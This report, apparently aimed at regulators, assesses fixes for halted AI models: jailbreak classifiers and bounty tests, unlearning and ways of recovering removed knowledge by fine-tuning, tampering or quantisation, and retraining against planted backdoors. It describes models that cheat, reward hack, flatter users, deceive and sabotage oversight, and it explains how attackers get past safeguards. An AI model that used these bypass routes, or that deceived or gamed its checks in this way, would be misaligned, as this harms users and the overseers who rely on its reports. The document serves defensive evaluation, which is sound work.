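Nasr and colleagues propose a stricter standard for testing defences. Testers should assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, as cryptographers have long done. They should tailor the attack to the defence and use skilled people as well as programs. They should also be wary of automatic graders, since an attack can fool the grader as well as the model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their own successes by hand. They advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence, which they know best, and then to make it easy for others to try.

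Even a test that meets this standard can't prove that a defence is sound. At most, in the paper's words, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken". By this standard, Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for Fable 5's new classifier is only a starting point, because it covers one technique that the company already knew about.

### Teaching the model to refuse, or adding a filter

Developers commonly patch a jailbreak by training the model to refuse or by adding a classifier that blocks the request or the answer. How well either patch works against new attacks depends largely on the examples in its training data.

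A patch built from examples of known attacks tends to stop known attacks. All three of the training methods that Nasr and colleagues tested were built this way, as were at least three of the four filters. One of the training methods, Circuit Breakers, was among the strongest available in 2024, but Peng and colleagues report that outsiders publicly broke it within hours of its release. The training that helped image classifiers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier, but it protected only against the types of attack used in training.

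*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, developed at Anthropic. The developer first writes a constitution, which is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes many examples of both kinds of content, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them. The classifier trains on the results, so it learns to recognise a forbidden subject in many forms, which should help it with new attacks.

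Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of patch on a sample of prompts written by human testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them. Training the model to refuse reduced this only to about 14 per cent. Adding a classifier that read the prompts cut it to 2 per cent, and adding a second that read the answers cut it to 0.5 per cent. The starting figure is low, probably because the testers disguised their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model often gave no harmful answer.

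The researchers also ran automated attacks about chemical weapons, including types kept out of the classifiers' training. These succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model that relied on refusal training, and less than 5 per cent of the time once classifiers protected it. This is fairly strong evidence that a classifier can generalise to new kinds of prompt. It is not evidence about other subjects, because a classifier trained to detect chemical weapons content is not trained to detect cyberattacks. If a government halted a model over a cyber jailbreak, the developer would need to test a classifier built to detect cyberattacks.

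### Patching from a few examples

A developer who has just received a report of a jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it. Peng and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak can be patched from so few examples. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, covering a range of harmful requests. The defender used these and some harmless prompts to retrain a filter on incoming requests.

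Retrained on one example of each attack method, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three models. Against unseen variants of the methods, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15, so about one in 16 of the attacks that used to work still did. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

For one of the weaker patches, the researchers had a language model write rules that blocked prompts containing certain patterns of characters. After a single example of each attack method, these rules reduced the success of attacks of the reported kind more than 15-fold. But their performance fell much more on the variants than the retrained filter's did. A reviewer who saw results only for the reported technique might have accepted either patch.

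The researchers prepared the variants themselves, so these results are weak evidence of how the retrained filter would perform against an attacker who studies it and tries to beat it. The approach also depends on the developer noticing a new jailbreak soon after someone starts using it. Quick detection may be enough if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but not if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

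Three of the five researchers, including Peng, later worked on Constitutional Classifiers. Developers now repair real jailbreaks in a similar way, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The 2024 experiment makes it plausible that such a patch would stop the reported technique and many closely similar ones, but it doesn't make it likely that the patch would stop every jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

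Sharma and colleagues had people try to jailbreak a model guarded by an early version of their classifiers. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. They told the testers how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

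The prototype that showed this robustness also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computation. But they tested this version with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human effort are evidence about the much stricter prototype.

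The testers also exposed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, by which time participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak at that point. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that by the end, four teams among the 339 participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. The two tests may have used different versions of the system, but similar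 amounts of effort led to opposite answers about whether a universal jailbreak existed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then redesigned the system. The older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second never saw the prompt, and attackers had learned to exploit this. The researchers replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. To save computing power, they next had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal signals.

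Testers attacked all four systems. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing, compared with the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
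| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The filter has clearly become much cheaper to run. It adds almost nothing to the computing bill and refuses one request in 2,000, so a company can reasonably leave it switched on.

The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker than it looks. Testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but they made far fewer attempts than on the older system. Even if the final system were as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the older one, testers would have had about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. This rough calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and the tests alike, and neither is quite true.

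The result for the two-stage system without a probe is more worrying. Testers in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some in the same system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone would have made the system look much safer than it was.

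A low average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other harmless questions. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered one of its filters, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic soon corrected that case, but a student or a biologist may run into many others.

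### How much work it takes to break a safeguard

Since skilled attackers usually get past a model's safeguards eventually, some testers now measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but that the work required had grown. For one leading model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. For another model released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

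A 40-fold increase is real progress, but it comes from one comparison of two models on one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on this testing at AISI, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One model, he says, took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Models from different companies also varied, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A figure for how hard a model is to jailbreak therefore means little without the subject it was tested on.

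Davies attributes the gains mainly to the money and effort companies have spent on safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained about 10 per cent of the variation in its robustness. A jailbreak is therefore unlikely to go away just because the next model is smarter. Davies also says his team has become better at attacking each time the defenders have improved, so the seven-hour figure reflects both a better safeguard and a better attacker.

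Later tests showed similar unevenness. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

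*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Franco made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on two Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and had three AI judges check every apparent success. Old, fixed methods of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. Franco's conclusion appears to contradict FAR.AI's result because the two tests differ. Franco counted individual harmful answers across ten categories of harm, while FAR.AI looked for a single method that works throughout a dangerous subject, so a model can easily fail Franco's test and pass FAR.AI's. Franco's report is dated 15 June, before Anthropic released its new classifier, so it can't be used to judge that repair.

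### Finding and fixing flaws with government testers

A company can also invite skilled attackers to test its system, repair what they find and let them try again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two examples. In one, from July 2025, researchers at CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but by combining them with an attack on the AI itself, they could take over the computer in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

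That is admirably fast, but OpenAI gives no results from repeating the attack after the fix. Since the attack had worked about half the time, even 20 failed repeats would have been strong evidence that the fix worked. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has since referred to "concrete security improvements" from this work, also without figures.

The work with UK AISI is closer to what a reviewer of a repair would want. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. Unlike outsiders, the testers could use versions of the model without some of its guardrails, read the reasoning of the AI monitors and switch off individual safeguards. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain a classifier, and others exposed settings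 that let harmful material bypass the filters completely.

OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This argument is reasonable for someone developing an attack, but less reassuring for people who get a finished attack from somebody else, since they can skip the failed attempts that would have exposed them.

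OpenAI also used a set of AISI's jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measured the monitors on the same set. The new rounds of attack are much better evidence because AISI's testers could change their methods after each repair.

Outside testers can't always verify a patch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked.

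### What an unbroken patch shows

If nobody has broken a patch, a developer can claim at most that attackers with a certain skill, access and budget failed to break it in a certain time. Changing any of these conditions can change the result. The two-stage classifier withstood bounty hunters but failed against experts with better tools, and AISI's testers could do in hours what might take a novice far longer.

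That limited claim can still be enough to end a halt. Suppose a government stopped a model because any user could get help with a cyberattack in 10 minutes. If the same expert team, with full knowledge of the new safeguard, now needs several weeks, most of the people the government was worried about can no longer carry out the attack. But several weeks of expert work wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service, so if that was the worry, the government would need another reason to let the model return.

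The official should ask how long the same team took to jailbreak the model on the same subject before and after the patch. Otherwise, a long attack time may only mean that the testers were slow. The official should also ask when the tests took place, because a jailbreak published since then can cut weeks of work to minutes for anyone who reads it.

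## Unlearned knowledge and attempts to recover it

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. A jailbreak can only extract knowledge the model has. If a developer could remove everything a model knows about making dangerous viruses, even an attacker who got past every safeguard would learn nothing useful about making them from the model.

A regulator has good reasons to prefer removing knowledge from a model to adding a filter. Relying on a filter means trusting that attackers won't get around it, and the record of jailbreak patches is discouraging. A thief who copies the weights also gets the model without its filter, whereas knowledge that has really been removed is missing from every copy.

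Unlearning is most promising for failures that depend on specialised facts, so much of the research concerns biology. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned it among its repairs in 2026, and it wouldn't have suited most of their failures. A model that deceives its users doesn't do so because it knows some particular fact. Hacking depends more on knowledge, but much of that knowledge is also useful for ordinary programming.

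### How developers try to make a model forget

The developer usually prepares two collections of text, one about the forbidden subject and one about things the model should still know. The simplest methods train the model against its own answers on the forbidden subject. Training normally adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions of a text get worse. In a method called gradient difference, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the developer lowers this total instead:

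loss on the texts to keep − loss on the forbidden texts

The total falls when the model gets better at predicting the texts to keep or worse at predicting the forbidden ones. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has a similar aim, but it treats the forbidden answers as replies that people dislike.

Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes these numbers in a random direction when the text is about the forbidden subject and otherwise keeps them close to their old values. Circuit Breakers, one of the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, works similarly.

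All these methods adjust the weights of the existing model, usually only slightly, because larger changes would damage its other abilities. Distillation is a more drastic method in which the developer makes a model unlearn the subject, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first model's outputs. The new model should learn the abilities that appear in those outputs, but not any knowledge of the subject that remains hidden in the first model's weights.

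### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Testers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security, to measure how much knowledge a model has left after unlearning. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25 per cent of them right.

A score near 25 per cent after unlearning could mean that the model no longer knows the answers. It could also mean that the answers are still in the weights and the training has only made them hard to reach. To find out, testers use relearning, which is brief further training that brings back what unlearning was meant to remove. They then calculate how much of the lost accuracy has returned:

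recovered share = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly at first, 30 per cent after unlearning and 65 per cent after relearning. Unlearning lowered its score by 40 percentage points and relearning raised it by 35, so relearning recovered 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, of the loss.

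If testers retrain a model on the test answers, a high recovered share may mean that the model learned the answers again rather than that the knowledge was hidden. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by dividing the facts into groups that reveal almost nothing about each other. The testers make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on most of the groups, and test it on the one they left out.

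Learning the dates of other events doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If, after unlearning, retraining on other dates makes the model answer many such questions correctly again, the answers must have been in its weights all along. Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on all but one group of them. It scored only 31 per cent on the remaining group, so the training had taught it very little about those birthdays.

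### What relearning brought back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) on Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights. They then retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. All three methods failed on knowledge from the model's original training. Accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

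This figure, which Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate, makes recovery look more complete than the recovered share does. In the example above, a model that stayed at 30 per cent would have a recovered share of zero but a recovery rate of 30/70, or 43 per cent (assuming the original model still scored 70). A recovery rate of 88 per cent would correspond to a recovered share of 79 per cent, which is still a bad result for unlearning.

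Two of the three methods did much better on the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates for those two methods were below 35 per cent. Testing unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Regulators should ask developers for results on knowledge the model acquired in its original training.

Deeb and Roger's test can also miss hidden knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of the model's weights, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. The test also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, because training on one task improves performance on others. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed.

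In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights. They then fine-tuned each version on just ten texts from outside the forbidden subject. The original model had scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Accuracy after the method | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10 unrelated texts | Recovered share |
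|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than training the model to refuse, even though RMU was meant to go deeper. With 1,000 unrelated texts, all three versions recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7 per cent by altering its internal signals while it ran. They did not change its weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

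Some of the recovered accuracy on multiple-choice questions may come from a restored ability to guess well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right. Better guessing could therefore explain part of a rise from 30 to 62 per cent, but not all of it.

### Tampering as a test

Fine-tuning and altering internal signals are both forms of tampering, in which testers change the model instead of just sending it prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should use tampering even on models the public can't modify. Tampering puts more stress on a safeguard than most users could, much as engineers design buildings to withstand heavier loads than they expect.

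They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 and attacked the results with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The original model scored 70 per cent on the biology questions. The table gives results for five of the methods, with the best version of each:

| Method | After unlearning | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest tampering | Recovered share with tampering |
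|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Representation rerouting (Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% |
| TAR (designed to resist tampering) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

The recovered shares for the other three methods were between 84 and 88 per cent. TAR was an apparent exception, but a developer could hardly offer the TAR model to the public, because it had trouble writing fluently and its score on a test of conversation fell from 78 to 12 per cent.

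Some of the fine-tuning used papers on the forbidden subject, so Che and colleagues did not separate hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge as cleanly as Deeb and Roger did. But the fine-tuning was brief, with at most 128 texts and 16 weight updates. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One update is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology from nothing.

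A reviewer can't try every prompt, but can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt might extract. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned versions of the model, including one that other researchers had released. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. This was still true of 60 versions when the UK AI Security Institute tried attacks that most of the team hadn't seen. All 65 were versions of one small model, so a reviewer would need to check that the method also works for larger ones.

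### Knowledge that returns when the model is compressed

Developers often compress a model so that it needs less memory and runs more cheaply. A common technique is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can restore unlearned knowledge without further training. Models trained to forget news articles and the Harry Potter novels while keeping their other abilities retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent.

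Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, and the rounding done in compression can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that the old and new values are likely to become identical when the change is smaller than half the gap between permitted values. The gaps are 16 times as wide in four-bit compression as in eight-bit compression, so four-bit compression erases larger changes.

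Zhang and colleagues made bigger changes to the weights that mattered most, which helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. *KUDA* (2026) reports a newer method whose unlearning mostly survived both four-bit and eight-bit compression, although the four-bit models lost some general ability.

After a halt, a developer could make a model unlearn a subject, have it tested, then compress it to save money and unknowingly restore the knowledge, even though nobody attacked the model. The official should therefore insist on test results for the compressed version that users will get.

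### Models that never learned the subject

Lee and colleagues' experiments help explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model, until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. Someone who compared only the models' outputs would have concluded that its knowledge of Korean was gone.

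The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Both imitators had learned to produce the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed came from their starting weights. This is the reasoning behind using distillation to remove knowledge, and distilling from unlearned models also made relearning much slower in these experiments.

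Training a new model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It partly damages the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and mixing in random noise, then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version withstood relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the forbidden data, but it still needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power used to train that model.

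UNDO worked less well on WMDP. It made relearning harder in Gemma 2, an open model with two billion weights, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by almost 5 per cent. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little after damaging it, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as in its original training. That is plausible, but testing it will require a bigger budget.

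To keep the knowledge out from the start, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline they then ran a classifier on some of these to determine which to keep. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

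The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

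This is the best evidence so far that a developer can make a language model durably ignorant of a subject, but the models were weak by current standards, and the researchers tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. The attack also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP tests and texts cost more than $200,000, and material about real weapons might be harder still to collect.

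A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but combining the supplied passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Removal therefore offers less protection when the model is an agent that can search the web, though a user who can find the information there may not need the agent.

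Filtering is also poorly suited to repairing a halted model, because the developer has to train a new model, which may count as a different system. It makes more sense for preparing the successor.

### Where the methods stand in late 2026

Work published since *Deep Ignorance* has strengthened the case for acting during the original training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from training texts instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models. The largest needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine, but it had fewer than two billion weights, so the trend may not hold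 for models the size of Fable 5.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to handle forbidden documents that a filter misses. During training, text labelled as forbidden changes only a designated set of weights, which the developer can later disable. In the experiments, unlabelled text on the same subject also tended to change mostly those weights. When some labels were wrong, the method removed biology knowledge better than filtering did. A developer might keep the designated weights in a version for trusted users, much as Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a few partners.

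Progress on existing models is harder to judge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods mainly alter the largest components of a model's internal representations, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. Its own method also alters smaller components, and those changes largely survive relearning. The paper reports that, after relearning, models treated with its method were markedly less accurate on computer security questions than models treated with earlier methods.

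*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an improvement to NPO on the biology questions, again with Zephyr. Relearning from 60 samples reduced standard NPO's unlearning score, where higher is better, from 0.74 to 0.37, while the improved version still scored 0.64. A test with 60 samples is too small to support the paper's conclusion that its method effectively prevents recovery, given that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps.

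Unlearning can also damage a model without its developer noticing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that words from the forbidden subject can make the model's answers worse when they appear in harmless questions. A nurse who mentions a virus while asking about hospital laundry might get a poor answer. Regression tests after unlearning should therefore include harmless questions that use the forbidden subject's vocabulary.

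Developers must still choose between a cheap method that mostly hides knowledge and an expensive one that prevents the model from learning it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) states that attackers need orders of magnitude more computing power to undo data filtering than to undo safeguards added later. Nobody has published comparable evidence for a model as capable as those halted in 2026.

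### Models offered only as a service

A developer could object that most of these recoveries require access to the weights. People who can use a model only through a website can't fine-tune it or alter its internal signals, so hidden knowledge may be safe enough. Che and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Their prompt attacks recovered less than 5 per cent of the unlearned knowledge for five of the eight methods, and about 30 per cent at worst. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may not strictly require removing knowledge that is hard enough to reach.

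The objection is reasonable while the weights stay private, but someone may steal them, or the developer may publish them and be unable to recall the copies. According to *TamperBench* (2026), the best models with published weights are only several months behind the best private ones, so a regulator will probably face the same dangerous abilities in models that anyone can modify.

Some customers who fine-tune a private model could undo the repair by accident. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed by fine-tuning on only ten unrelated texts. A developer that offers fine-tuning should train the repaired model on the kind of harmless data its customers use, then test it again for the forbidden knowledge.

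How much the recovery of unlearned knowledge matters depends on why the government halted the model. For a private model that nobody outside the developer can fine-tune, suppressing the knowledge and adding a good filter may be enough. The official could make approval conditional on the weights staying private, and require new evidence before the developer publishes them or lets customers fine-tune the model.

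## Retraining a model to stop misbehaving

Unlearning can do little about a model that lies to its users or acts without permission, because these failures don't depend on knowing a particular fact. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on examples of good behaviour or reward it for behaving well. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of such tendencies, and hopes that more reinforcement learning will produce better successors.

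Developers can't easily tell whether this kind of retraining has worked. Suppose a model misleads one user in 500 and nobody knows why. If the developer sees fewer lies after retraining, the tendency may be gone, or it may survive in situations that the tests don't cover. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by planting a known fault, as Gao and colleagues did with their secret phrase, then retraining the model and testing it under the conditions where the fault would appear if it remained.

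### Planted faults

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early experiment of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then to act maliciously. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the fault could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. A model that reacts only to the exact trigger looks safer to testers who don't know the trigger, even though it still has the fault.

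He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of retraining on newer models in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first trained each model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen option E. To measure cheating, they counted how often the model switched to the hinted answer on questions it got right without a hint. The training raised this rate from 26 to 70 per cent for the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

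They then tried to repair the model with 1,000 other questions that contained hints. In fine-tuning, the model learned to copy correct reasoning and answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward for the right option and a penalty for the planted one. They also designed a variant called PEARL, in which the model sometimes must continue from the middle of a dishonest answer and earns a reward for recovering. They reasoned that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts badly may carry on as before.

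The table shows how often the repaired GPT-OSS-20B cheated, first straight after the repair and then after two kinds of further training:

| Repair | Straight after | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Right after the repair, all three versions cheated less than the model had before anyone planted the fault. But harmless further training roughly doubled each one's cheating rate. Developers often keep training a model after fixing one problem, so a reviewer needs results for the version that people will use.

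PEARL's advantage rests on few test questions. Only about 115 of the 200 counted towards the rate, so 2 per cent is two or three questions per run. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of cheating.

A low cheating rate can also mean that the repair broke the model. When He and colleagues tried a simple form of unlearning on Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate fell to 0.6 per cent, the lowest of any method. But this was also the worst repair, because the model now correctly answered fewer than 1 per cent of the questions with hints, down from 43 per cent before the researchers planted the fault.

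Retraining that removes one fault can strengthen another. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to give the same answer when the framing of a question changes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven versions of it on models with planted faults. Two versions almost eliminated reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. But sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, got worse in about three-quarters of the tests, possibly because a model that always flatters its users is already consistent and the training reinforces the habit.

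These results may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that what researchers learn from the internals of models with planted faults depends strongly and unpredictably on how they trained the fault in. The success of a repair could depend on this too. Tests on planted faults can still identify poor candidates for removing natural ones, but a method that passes them also needs testing on the model that failed.

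### Narrow bad training and its repair

The training data that causes a failure can also be about a different subject from the failure itself. Betley and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly, so a developer who searched the training data for bank robberies would not find the cause.

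Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to reward hack, or cheat, on real coding tasks deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious. Deception and sabotage are behaviours that might lead someone to halt a model.

Wang and colleagues took a model that gave misaligned answers after being trained on insecure code, and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, the misaligned answers no longer appeared in their tests. The examples didn't have to be about safety or ethics.

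In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues then tested similar repairs with prompts that resembled the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions. Misaligned answers became ten times as common when the prompt also told the model to format each answer as Python code. The rate was still only 0.41 per cent, or about ten answers in 2,400, so the retraining had removed most of the problem.

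The hidden fault was much larger when the researchers mixed harmless conversations with the insecure code from the start. This is closer to what happens when bad examples slip into a large training set. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 22 per cent when it had to answer in the Python format. Testers who didn't know about the insecure code would have no reason to try that format. Anyone checking a repair therefore needs to know what data the developer used to train the model, including any that the developer suspects caused the failure.

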